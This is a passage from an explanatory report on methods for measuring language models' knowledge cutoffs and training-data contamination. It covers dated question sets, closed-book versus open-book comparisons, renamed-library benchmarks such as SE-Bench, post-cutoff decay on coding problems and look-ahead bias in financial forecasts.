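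Li and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve with a high level, a decline and a low level, and reported the first month at the low level. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled sets to see how much the reported month depended on the choice of questions.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
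|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
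| Qwen3.8-27B | None | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |

The measured date is the first month in which the model does badly, so its knowledge ends a little earlier. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge would therefore end in May, close to its stated cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have some knowledge from well after its stated February cutoff, but the resampled dates go as far back as March, so the gap may be small.

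Harder questions probably don't explain these declines. Four older models answered the same questions and stayed close to 25%, the score for guessing, throughout.

Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, even though its training data run to July. The last five months of data apparently had little effect on its score. The model could still have learned from a manual from that period, since the test covers only financial facts.

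The date can also differ by subject within one model. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 for questions about market movements and in August 2026 for questions about the economy and public policy. The date for product documentation could differ from both.

In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) estimated models' knowledge cutoffs by testing them on daily events from Wikipedia and, in one case, on the version numbers of software packages. Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but on both kinds of question it seemed to know no more than models with a January 2026 cutoff. Shankar stresses that all his dates are estimates.

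### Newer material from later training

One possible explanation for Opus 5 is that its newest data entered late in training and covered little of what Shankar asked about. He says developers train the model on a smaller amount of specialised, high-quality text between pre-training and post-training. They can also build several releases on the same pre-trained model. He estimates that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards all share one pre-trained model, whose data ends around late December 2025.

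The later stages can therefore use text that didn't exist when pre-training began. This matters especially for software documentation, because developers want their models to write code that works with current libraries. If a developer added recent API references at a late stage, a quiz on news or finance might not detect it. An evaluator who relies on a measured date should include some dated questions from the product's field.

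### How much developers disclose

Evaluators wouldn't need these estimates if they could search the training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pre-training. The average release met 8.9 of them. Releases with open weights but little access to the data averaged 5.2, and those with open data and code averaged 16.1.

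All 14 releases in the more open group, and none of the 27 others, described their data well enough for outsiders to obtain it. An evaluator could therefore search the data for those 14 directly to see whether it included a manual.

No release came with a full report of the overlap between its training data and its tests. This is a demanding requirement because the report must cover every test of ability for which the developer publishes a score. Llama 3.1 did not meet it, although Meta reported overlap for several major tests. Even a full report wouldn't establish whether a model had read the relevant documentation, because a developer can search the training data for leaked test items without searching for the manuals they were based on.

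Disclosure isn't steadily improving either. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Islam and Zaman didn't cover fully closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, and their requirements didn't include the training cutoff.

For closed models, the developer's page is usually the best source for cutoff dates, though it may give less detail than it used to. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a single date of June 2026 for each of its four current models and referred readers to another page for the separate cutoffs for reliable knowledge and training data.

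Third-party lists are useful mainly for finding these pages. Jozefiak, in *How stale is your AI?*, found published cutoffs for 10 of 20 models in September 2026. His list marks the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash as "not established", but Li and colleagues found a date of March 2026 in Google's documentation.

### A date check that changes a result

*Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can repair Java programs that break when a library they depend on changes. Each of the 103 programs had stopped compiling because a new version of the library removed or altered something the program used. The models received the code and the error message, and some prompts also listed the library's changes. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, fully repaired 28 of the programs.

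Reyes and colleagues compared the libraries' release dates with the models' training cutoffs and found that every new version had come out before the cutoffs. The models could have learned the new versions from their documentation or from other people's code, so the test may not measure how well they adapt to unfamiliar changes. The 27% success rate applies to changes that the models may already have known about, and it could be lower for a library released after the cutoffs.

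They can't have checked the release dates against a stated cutoff for two of the five models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5, because they list those cutoffs as not disclosed.

The date check shows only that recall was possible. Adding the list of library changes to the basic prompt raised o3-mini's repairs only from 24 to 26, as one would expect if it already knew the changes. But the error messages sometimes contained the answer, which could also explain the small gain. One message listed all four forms of a command that the new version would accept. In another case, o3-mini replaced a deleted command with `getEnchantment()`, which doesn't exist in the new version, so any earlier exposure hadn't taught it the right name.

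### Dating the pump

The same procedure changes some of the conclusions about the invented laboratory pump. Suppose Model B has a cutoff of January 2025 and came out in June 2025, and Model A has a cutoff of January 2026 and came out in May 2026. The evaluator lists four facts that the questions depend on and searches for the earliest public trace of each.

| Fact | Earliest trace found | Could Model B have seen it? | Could Model A have seen it? |
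|---|---|---|---|
| Code 4 means blocked tubing on the first pump | Distributor's catalogue, November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| The first pump's maximum flow rate | First manual, March 2025 | Uncertain | Yes |
| The redesigned pump has a motor temperature sensor | Patent application, November 2025 | No | Yes |
| Code 4 means an overheated motor on the redesigned pump | Second manual, September 2026 | No | No |

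A correct answer from Model B about the meaning of code 4 on the first pump may be recall, because the catalogue came out two months before the model's cutoff. If the manual were the only source, the model could not have recalled the meaning.

The flow rate became public after Model B's stated cutoff but before its release. The evaluator can drop that question or keep it and mark it as uncertain. If Model B does badly on other questions about laboratory equipment from early 2025, it is less likely to have read the manual, but a late stage of training could still have included it.

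The patent application describes the temperature sensor but not the alarm codes. Model A might therefore have learned that the redesigned pump can detect an overheated motor, but not which code the pump shows. Only the new meaning of code 4 is safe to use with both models, provided the search didn't miss an earlier source.

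## Testing with the documentation withheld, supplied or renamed

Publication dates show only what a model could have read. An evaluator can test how much it remembers by asking the same questions twice, once without the documentation (closed-book) and once with it (open-book). A high closed-book score suggests that the model remembers the product, although some answers may be easy to guess. A high open-book score is harder to interpret. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) notes that the answers may have come from either the supplied text or memory.

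It helps to repeat both tests on a second product that the model has never encountered and that is as similar as possible to the first. The evaluator then has four scores to compare.

### Four scores and three differences

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on a laboratory pump whose manual has been online for years, and on a similar pump whose manual nobody has published. These invented scores are the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly:

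| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Published pump | 62% | 81% |
| Unseen pump | 4% | 58% |

Three differences between the scores are useful:

- **Recall** is the published pump's closed-book score minus the unseen pump's, or 62 − 4 = 58 points. The 4% is roughly what the model gets from lucky guesses and from conventions that many pumps share, so subtracting it leaves what the model remembers about the published pump.
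- **Use of the documentation** is the unseen pump's open-book score minus its closed-book score, or 58 − 4 = 54 points. The model has no memory of this pump, so the gain comes from the manual in the prompt.
- **Help from memory when the documentation is supplied** is the published pump's open-book score minus the unseen pump's, or 81 − 58 = 23 points.

Supplying a pump's manual raises the model's score by 19 points on the published pump, from 62% to 81%, and by 54 points on the unseen pump. The gain is smaller on the published pump because the model could already answer most of the questions without the manual. An evaluator who tested only that pump might underestimate how much a manual helps.

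The 23-point difference is the most useful figure for a manufacturer with a new product. One that tested the model open-book on its old pump would expect about 81% on the next one, but 58% is more realistic. Training data can help even when the manual is in the prompt. The model may fail to use the right page but recall the fact from training, or interpret a terse sentence correctly because it was trained on a forum thread that explained it.

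The 23 points are the net effect of memory on the score, not the share of answers that came from memory. The model may have recalled many answers that it could also have found in the manual, and those don't add to the difference. Memory can also lower the score, as when a model gives an alarm code's old meaning despite having the new manual. If memory raised the score by 30 points and lowered it by 7, the difference would still be 23.

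The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions about each pump, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point difference would run from about 11 to 35 points.

### When one set of questions is harder

Recall and help from memory both compare one product with another, so they are only meaningful if the two sets of questions are equally difficult. A model that remembered nothing about either pump would still do worse on the unseen one if that pump's manual spread its answers over several tables while the published pump's manual gave each answer in a single sentence.

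To check whether one manual is harder than the other, the evaluator could give both open-book tests to an older model whose training ended before either pump existed. If the older model scores 52% on the published pump and 40% on the unseen one, memory can't explain its 12-point gap. About 12 of the 23 points separating the evaluated model's scores would then probably reflect difficulty, leaving about 11 for memory. This is only an estimate, because a stronger model may have less trouble with the harder manual. People who know neither pump could take the tests instead of the older model.

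A real comparison has this weakness. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, tested models on 3,591 documents that paid writers had invented, each roughly 1,000 words long and describing imaginary people, places and events. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, an older set of questions with documents from Wikipedia. They measured how many of the words in the reference answer also appeared in the model's answer. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got these scores:

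| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (published) | 92.96% | 86.80% |
| RepLiQA (invented) | 8.59% | 60.85% |

The three differences are 84, 52 and 26 points. The first is so large that GPT-4o must have remembered much of what TriviaQA asks about. The model even did slightly worse with the document than without it, which Monteiro and colleagues attribute to distracting material in the text.

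The 26 points are much less reliable, because the two tests aren't matched. RepLiQA's annotators could add details and clarifications to their answers, so a model had more words to miss. About a fifth of RepLiQA's questions have no answer in the document, and a model should decline to answer them. The score without documents excludes these questions, but the score with documents appears to include them.

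The gap between the two open-book scores also ranges from 9 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 40 for Cohere's Command R+. All the models faced the same questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this range. Some models may rely on memory more than others, but the scoring could also be responsible, because it rewards long answers and Command R+ tended to write short ones.

Models can sometimes guess the answer to a question even when the document it's based on is invented. One RepLiQA question asks what the banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore. The answer is death, as in real Irish folklore, and GPT-3.5 got it without the document. Every unseen dataset therefore needs its own closed-book test. Dou and colleagues ran one on CL-bench by removing the context from its tasks.

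### Finding a product the model doesn't know

The unseen product can be old and public. Many public products are so obscure that a model has learned almost nothing about them, and an evaluator can find them by testing the model.

*Option-GRPO* (2026) used this approach to choose 12 software libraries for experiments with the open model Qwen3-32B. All 12 were public before February 2025, when Qwen3's developers assembled its training data. The researchers drew names at random from each library and gave the model 200 closed-book prompts per library. The model's highest recall was 19.5%, for a library called Daft, which is below the 25% at which earlier research had counted a library as known.

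Neither threshold is a natural boundary, and a model that recalls a fifth of a library's names has learned something about it. If Daft were the unseen product in a four-score comparison, that partial memory would raise both of its scores, and the evaluator would underestimate both recall and how much memory helps. Recall of the same library can also differ between models, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three older models.

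If a model fails to write a working program in a closed-book test, it may not know the library or it may have made a programming mistake. *LibEvoBench* (2026) includes a task that avoids this ambiguity because programming skill helps little with it. The model receives only a function's full name and the library's version, and must write out the function's signature, which lists the inputs it accepts.

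*NovelAPIBench* (2026) selects tasks separately for each model. It includes functions released before a model's cutoff if the model still performs poorly on them, on the grounds that selecting by release date can miss gaps in a model's knowledge. Each of the six models received between 1,569 and 1,740 tasks, and 1,405 tasks were common to all six.

Selecting tasks that a model fails can bias the four-score comparison. A model fails some tasks because it doesn't know the function and others because they are hard, so the selected set includes both kinds. If the evaluator compares this set with an ordinary set about a famous library, the famous library will look easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

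### Renaming a familiar library

Evaluators can get a much closer match by using the same product on both sides of the comparison. They take a library the model knows well, rename its functions, and rewrite the documentation to use the new names. The tasks stay the same, so they should be about equally difficult under either set of names.

*When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) reported the first tests of this kind. It renamed NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, to BeatNum, and the data-analysis library Pandas to Monkey. A longer study, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested 17 models on the renamed libraries and some of those models on the originals too. The strongest model was OpenAI's Codex, which is far weaker than current models. The scores below are the percentage of problems Codex solved in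 a single attempt. In the open-book condition, the prompt included descriptions and examples of exactly the functions the solution needed.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 62% | 60% |
| NumPy renamed as BeatNum | 20% | 33% |
| Pandas | 54% | 50% |
| Pandas renamed as Monkey | 3% | 19% |

For NumPy, recall comes to 42 points, use of the documentation to 13 and help from memory to 27. For Pandas, the figures are 51, 16 and 31. Documentation slightly lowered scores on the original libraries, so a test on those alone would have made the documentation look useless. It raised scores on the renamed libraries, but they stayed far below the original scores even though Codex was given the right functions.

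The 20% for undocumented BeatNum is suspiciously high for a library that no model had seen. With ten attempts per problem, Codex solved 60%. Some of the problems need only ordinary array arithmetic, not a library function. The new names are also easy to guess because Zan and colleagues paraphrased the originals. For example, `cumsum` became `cumulative_sum`, `max` became `get_max` and `unique` became `uniq`. A model that knows NumPy can try likely variants, so its closed-book score on the renamed library can include some recall. The 42 points therefore probably understate how much Codex relied on recall of NumPy. Zan and colleagues acknowledge that the renaming may have made the test less valid.

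### SE-Bench and its meaningless names

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-BENCH*, solved the guessing problem with nonsense names. They put 268 common NumPy functions in a package called ZWC, where `mean` became `kocito`. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the documentation to describe ZWC as if it were a new package. Yuan and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model can learn a package through further training, so they needed one it couldn't already know.

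Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simple coding problems for the original NumPy, each with at least eight test cases. Single-function tasks centre on one function, while multi-function tasks combine at least three. Yuan and colleagues kept a problem only if three other strong models could all solve it with ordinary NumPy, and they checked a random 10% of the remaining problems by hand. This left 718 tasks for training and 699 for testing. The test set contains 259 single-function and 440 multi-function tasks.

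A model could still avoid the new names by using NumPy itself, so SE-Bench has several safeguards:

- ZWC puts all its data in its own type of array. NumPy arrays come with built-in commands, so without this a model could calculate an average by writing `.mean()` after an array and never need `kocito`.
- A solution fails if it imports NumPy.
- A program analyses the structure of the code to check that the returned value depends on ZWC's functions.
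- The solution must also pass every test case.

Yuan and colleagues first tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without further training. They gave it 64 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Qwen3-8B, best of 64 attempts | Single-function | Multi-function |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NumPy | over 90% | over 90% |
| Renamed package, closed-book | 0% | 0% |
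| Renamed package, open-book | 85.3% | 70.5% |

Qwen3-8B had 64 chances at each of 699 tasks and never succeeded, which is strong evidence that nobody can guess the names. It could solve nearly all of these problems with NumPy, but SE-Bench fails any solution that uses NumPy, so the zeros don't show that the model lacked useful knowledge.

The same 64 attempts raise the open-book scores, so a programmer who asks for one solution would succeed less than 85.3% of the time.

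In this comparison, the difference that measures recall is over 90 points, and the difference that measures use of the documentation is 85.3 points on single-function tasks and 70.5 on multi-function tasks. The third difference can't be calculated because Yuan and colleagues didn't report a score for ordinary NumPy with its documentation supplied.

Hallucinated function names reportedly account for most of the gap between the renamed package and ordinary NumPy. Even with the right documentation in its prompt, Qwen3-8B often wrote `zwc.mean`, which combines the new package's name with the old function's. A model that had never learned NumPy would be unlikely to make this mistake, though it would probably do much worse overall.

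### When training stores the documentation

SE-Bench's training experiments show that a model can train with documentation in its prompt and still fail to store it. Yuan and colleagues had models solve the training tasks open-book, then trained the models to reproduce the successful solutions. Open training kept the documentation in the prompt, while closed training removed it, so the model had to produce a name like `kocito` without seeing it. They then tested the models closed-book on new tasks and averaged the results over five attempts.

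Another experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts instead of giving it solutions to copy. A further comparison, ExpeL, added notes and worked examples from the model's earlier attempts to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

| Qwen3-8B, tested without documentation | Single-function | Multi-function |
|---|---|---|
| Open training | 0% | 0% |
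| Closed training | 39.6% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, open or closed | 0% | 0% |
| Closed training, then reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 17.9% |
| No training, notes in the prompt (ExpeL) | 47.1% | 15.5% |

Open and closed training used exactly the same solutions, so the difference in results came from the documentation in the prompt. With the names in view, the model could learn to copy them instead of storing them. The difference appeared in all five models that Yuan and colleagues trained, which came from two model families. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 50.6% on single-function tasks after closed training and zero after open training.

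Yuan and colleagues tested both versions again with the documentation supplied, which matched the prompts used in open training. The model from closed training still did better, which suggests that its advantage in the closed-book test didn't come only from having trained on similar prompts. The result fits the idea that memory helps even when the documentation is available. Both versions were given the same tasks, so difficulty can't explain it.

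Reinforcement learning failed because the standard method limits how much a single update can change a word's probability, and a nonsense name starts with a probability near zero. The method also makes attempts that score below average less likely, which may erase a name that the model has only begun to learn. When Yuan and colleagues removed both the limit and the penalty on below-average attempts and used larger updates, the score on single-function tasks rose to 51.0%. Restoring either one brought the score back to zero.

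Adding reinforcement learning after closed training raised the score, apparently without teaching the model more names. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify 100 failures from before this stage and 100 from after it. The share of errors caused by using commands that don't exist for ZWC's arrays fell from 37% to 10%, while the share caused by misremembered function names didn't fall significantly. In one example, the model stopped using an invented `.sum()` command and switched to Python's `sum` function. SE-Bench accepts this as long as the result depends on ZWC somewhere, so a model can improve its closed-book score by working around what it has forgotten.

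The results suggest that how documentation appears in training affects how much of it a model retains. Public code that uses a library rarely has the relevant manual page beside it, so training on that code probably resembles closed training. Training a model to answer questions with the manual in the prompt may leave much less of the manual in its weights, so a closed-book score of zero wouldn't prove that the model hadn't been trained on it.

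The zeros for open training don't apply to ordinary pre-training, where the model predicts the text of the manual itself and so can learn the names directly. Kirchenbauer's experiment with fictional events showed that training on documents alone can improve closed-book answers.

### What renaming leaves in place

The main objection to renaming is that it changes only the names. `kocito` still calculates an average, and ZWC's functions take the same inputs as NumPy's and combine in the same ways. Qwen3-8B has learned all of this from NumPy, so with the documentation in its prompt, it can work out a NumPy solution and then translate the names. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models with notes did something similar, revising NumPy solutions to fit the new package.

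The 85.3% therefore measures how well the model can learn new names for operations it already understands. It would be a poor predictor of the score on a package with an unfamiliar design, where the model would also have to learn from the documentation what the functions do and how they fit together. SE-Bench can't show how much lower that score would be, because every function in it has a familiar counterpart in NumPy.

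Yuan and colleagues wanted SE-Bench's tasks to be trivial for anyone who knew the new names, so that failures would reflect poor memory rather than poor reasoning. This becomes a problem when someone uses the open-book score as evidence that a model can learn a new product from its manual.

Renaming can also lower the open-book score, because the model may use the original package's names, as the `zwc.mean` errors show. A package that is actually new has no well-known original to cause such errors. An evaluator who sees only the total score can't separate this loss from the gain that comes from familiar logic.

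Yuan and colleagues also describe SE-Bench as permanently beyond what models learn in pre-training. This is too optimistic, because they published the code and data, so future models may train on the list of new names. Evaluators can easily avoid this problem by generating a new set of nonsense names for each test and keeping it private.

Familiar logic is harder to remove than familiar names. With the laboratory pump, an evaluator could change the brand and renumber the alarms, so that blocked tubing triggers code 9 instead of code 4. This would show whether the model had memorised the code numbers. But the model would still know that pumps raise alarms for blocked tubing and overheated motors, and what a technician usually does about them. To test whether it can learn how an unfamiliar pump works, the evaluator would also have to change the pump's behaviour, for example by having it reverse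 briefly to clear a blockage before sounding any alarm. The evaluator would then need new questions and answers, and would lose the close match in difficulty that made renaming attractive.

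## Comparing scores from before and after the cutoff

Evaluators can also leave a product as it is and compare a model's scores on tasks of the same kind from before and after the model's training cutoff. If the model does worse on the newer tasks, researchers call the drop post-cutoff decay, and many take it as a sign that the model memorized some of the older tasks.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) cites an early example of this comparison. In March 2023, Horace He tested GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems on the competition site Codeforces. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

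The comparison assumes that the old and new tasks are equally hard. A small difference in difficulty can't explain a score of ten on old tasks and zero on new ones, but most measured gaps are much smaller, and tasks change over time. Competition organisers may set harder problems as contestants improve. Later releases of a product often add specialised features, so questions about the newest manual may be harder even for someone who has just read it. The stated cutoff may also be a few months too early, in which case the model has seen some of the "new" tasks and the measured decay is too small.

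### Widely posted problems on Codeforces

Roberts and colleagues looked for a pattern that harder new problems alone wouldn't produce. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public GitHub repositories. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a September 2021 cutoff, write a program for every problem, and recorded the share of test cases each program passed. A model that had learned from posted solutions should do better on widely posted problems, but only if they predated its cutoff.

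In simplified form, their regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,D + c\,G$$

where $p$ is the probability of passing a test case, $D$ is the site's difficulty rating and $G$ is the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions. The coefficients can differ before and after the cutoff. The table shows $e^c$, the odds ratio for GitHub mentions, with its 95% confidence interval. A value above 1 means that the odds of passing rise with the number of mentions, and a value of 1 means that there is no association.

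| | Before the cutoff (6,738 problems) | After the cutoff (1,378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

For GPT-4, the association disappears at the cutoff. If widely posted problems were easier in some way that the difficulty rating misses, GPT-4 should have kept doing better on them after September 2021. The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) added a stricter condition in their conference slides for *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, requiring the associations before and after the cutoff to differ significantly from each other. GPT-4 meets this condition on Codeforces, but GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't.

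The effect is also small. If the logarithm is natural, a hundred times as many GitHub mentions would raise GPT-4's odds of passing by about 22%, which turns a 20% chance into a 23% chance. The size of the effect doesn't measure how much of GPT-4's score came from memory, because GitHub mentions are only a rough measure of exposure and the model may have trained on solutions to rarely mentioned problems too.

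Other things changed at the same time. The median length of the public test inputs went from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, and difficulty ratings predicted failure less strongly for the newer problems. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a hidden factor that affects both exposure and scores. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the regression counts every test case as a separate trial, and a faulty program tends to fail many of a problem's test cases together.

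They repeated the analysis on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program, but the models had to give the final answer directly. GPT-4's odds ratio for puzzles from before the cutoff was 1.478, and neither model solved any of the 72 puzzles from after it. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because no association can be estimated when a model never succeeds, and most of the site's easiest puzzles are old. A better argument, made in the slides, is that the models could hardly have answered the older puzzles correctly without having memorised some of the answers.

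### Drops that only some models show

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned dated problems into a regularly updated test. By May 2024 it held 511 problems published since May 2023 on Codeforces and two similar sites, LeetCode and AtCoder. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o's score dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, and Jain and colleagues give that month as its cutoff. Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

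LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so any one month's score is unreliable, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 60% to almost nothing. Harder problems are an unlikely explanation too, because other models didn't show the same drop. GPT-4-Turbo is the most useful comparison because its cutoff of April 2023 came before the first problem in the test, so it couldn't have seen any of them. If LeetCode's problems had become much harder in September, GPT-4-Turbo's score should have fallen as well, but Jain and colleagues found no drastic change.

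Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable over those months, even for the models that dropped on LeetCode. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed unusually high scores on the LeetCode contests from July and August 2023 and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses another method to check whether newer tasks were harder. Lang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 721 LeetCode tasks in four programming languages and divided the tasks into six periods by release date. GPT-4o's Java score fell from 52.0% to 32.8% and its Scala score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, but its OCaml and Haskell scores were low and hardly changed. Harder tasks should have lowered the scores in all four languages. Lang and colleagues suspect contamination in Java and Scala, since models train on little OCaml or Haskell code. LeetCode doesn't provide starter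 code for those two languages, so people have probably posted few solutions in them.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. GPT-4o scored 38.8% in Scala over all 721 tasks, which is higher than both Scala figures above, so those figures can't be averages for everything before and after the cutoff. They probably compare two of the six periods, and a different pair might have given a larger or smaller fall. About 21% of GPT-4o's OCaml and Haskell programs didn't compile, compared with 6% in Java. These failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the task and could hide some of the effect of harder tasks.

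### Correcting for difficulty with a second model

As in the four-score comparison, an evaluator can correct for difficulty by giving both groups of tasks to a second model that can't have been trained on either. LiveCodeBench used GPT-4-Turbo as this second model.

In the invented pump example, Model A's training data could include the first manual but not the second, and Model B's could include neither. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 tasks for each manual, leaving out any facts that were public before Model B's cutoff, and supplies the matching manual in each prompt.

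| | Old manual | New manual | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Model B | 48% | 41% | 7 points |

Model A's raw gap is 18 points. Model B can't have memorized either manual, so its 7-point drop probably reflects harder tasks. Subtracting that drop from Model A's raw gap leaves a corrected gap of 11 points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

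Eleven points sounds like a lot, but with 200 tasks per manual it could still be chance. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of the corrected gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.52 \times 0.48 + 0.48 \times 0.52 + 0.41 \times 0.59}{200}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 24.5 points, so the corrected gap isn't clearly above zero.

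The scores aren't independent, because both models answer the same tasks. A badly worded or unusually easy task tends to affect both models in the same way. An evaluator who keeps the result for every task can pair the models by calculating the difference between them on each task and averaging those differences. This cancels out much of the shared variation. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 4.9 points and the interval becomes roughly 1 to 21 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 400 tasks per manual for the same precision. Pairing helps much less if the models tend to fail on different tasks.

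Pairing makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the correction more valid. Subtracting points assumes that, without any memory, harder tasks would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They might instead lower both scores by the same proportion. Model B kept 41/48 of its score, and if Model A had done the same, it would have scored about 60% on the new manual. Its actual score of 52% is only 8 points lower. The choice between these assumptions matters more when the models differ greatly in ability, so the best comparison model is one of similar strength with an earlier cutoff.

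The corrected gap also includes any points Model A loses on the new manual by giving answers it memorized from the old one. If memorization raised Model A's score on the old manual by 6 points and lowered its score on the new one by 5, the corrected gap would be 11 points, but the old score would be inflated by only 6. The evaluator can check for this by counting how many of Model A's wrong answers about the new pump are correct for the old one.

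### Look-ahead bias in financial forecasts

Finance researchers call this problem look-ahead bias. They often test forecasting methods on past data, but a language model may have trained on text that reports what happened next. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), investment returns in such tests "often collapse once the model's knowledge window ends".

Some researchers train their own comparison models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, none trained on text from after its year. Leaving out so much text can make a model weaker, so the paper treats their results as a conservative lower bound on how well forecasting works. An ordinary model may score higher than ChronoGPT-Instruct because its training data included the outcomes or because it is more capable in general.

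Comparing model versions from the same family reduces this problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains each year's version from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. It estimates that look-ahead gives its instruction-tuned models an advantage of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) in predicting stock returns. It finds no significant advantage for the ChronoGPT models, which predicted poorly overall. A model may need a certain level of ability before its memory affects its forecasts, so a weak model could pass a contamination check that a stronger one would fail.

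Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that doesn't need a second model. Like Roberts and colleagues, who used GitHub mentions, they checked whether a model does better on items it is more likely to remember, but they measured memory directly by asking the model.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, classified 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. In a separate prompt, the model received only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the next trading day, and had to answer whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, or "unknown". The probabilities it gave to "up" and "down" add up to a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the model answers as if it knows the outcome.

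For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any news. Kodak had announced a government loan for making drug ingredients the day before, and its shares rose by roughly 318%. Across the whole period, the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases and had a recall score of at least 0.95 in about 23%.

Gao and colleagues then fitted a regression whose basic form is

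$$Y = \beta_1 S + \beta_2 L + \beta_3\,(S \times L) + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the next day's return, $S$ is the model's reading of the headline (1, 0 or −1) and $L$ is its recall score. If $\beta_3$ is positive, the forecasts work better where the model recalls more. Without this term, a one-step change in the model's reading went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall score added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, or about 32%. The 32% isn't the share of forecasting success that came from memory, because the method tests only whether memory contributes.

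The extra effect was no longer significant on 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the cutoff. This result adds little evidence, though Gao and colleagues treat it as confirmation. The recall score never exceeded 0.0001 in 2024, and a regression can't detect the effect of a variable that barely changes. In the Codeforces study, by contrast, the number of GitHub mentions still varied after the cutoff, so the lack of an association there is informative.

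The recall score's sharp drop at the cutoff is better evidence, because it shows that the score detects exposure during training. Gao and colleagues also found that the model's answers to the date-only prompt predicted returns on their own, so the model must have stored some real outcomes. It's less certain that this memory caused the better forecasts. The recall score was highest in 2020, when markets were volatile and the press covered them heavily, and headlines from that period may be more informative.

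In a second experiment, the model predicted companies' capital spending from transcripts of earnings calls. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall increased the effect of its forecasts by about 12%, a result that was only just statistically significant. The model's recall score was above 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases, probably because the press writes far less about a company's quarterly capital spending than about its share price.

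This approach could also work for documentation. An evaluator could first ask a model closed-book about each fact in a manual, then supply the manual and check whether the model does better on tasks that use facts it already knew. Some facts are both easy to remember and easy to find in the manual, so the evaluator would still need to compare the results with those of a model that has no memory of the product.

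### *Test of Time* and the wording of questions

These comparisons would be much less useful if a model could be contaminated and still show no decay. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time* that decay can appear or disappear depending on how evaluators write questions from the same source material.

The study started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the public archive arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions based on theorems in the papers, another model removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people checked the rest. This left 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer and requiring at least five steps of reasoning. Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered them without the papers or web search. Each developer's two models had different cutoffs.

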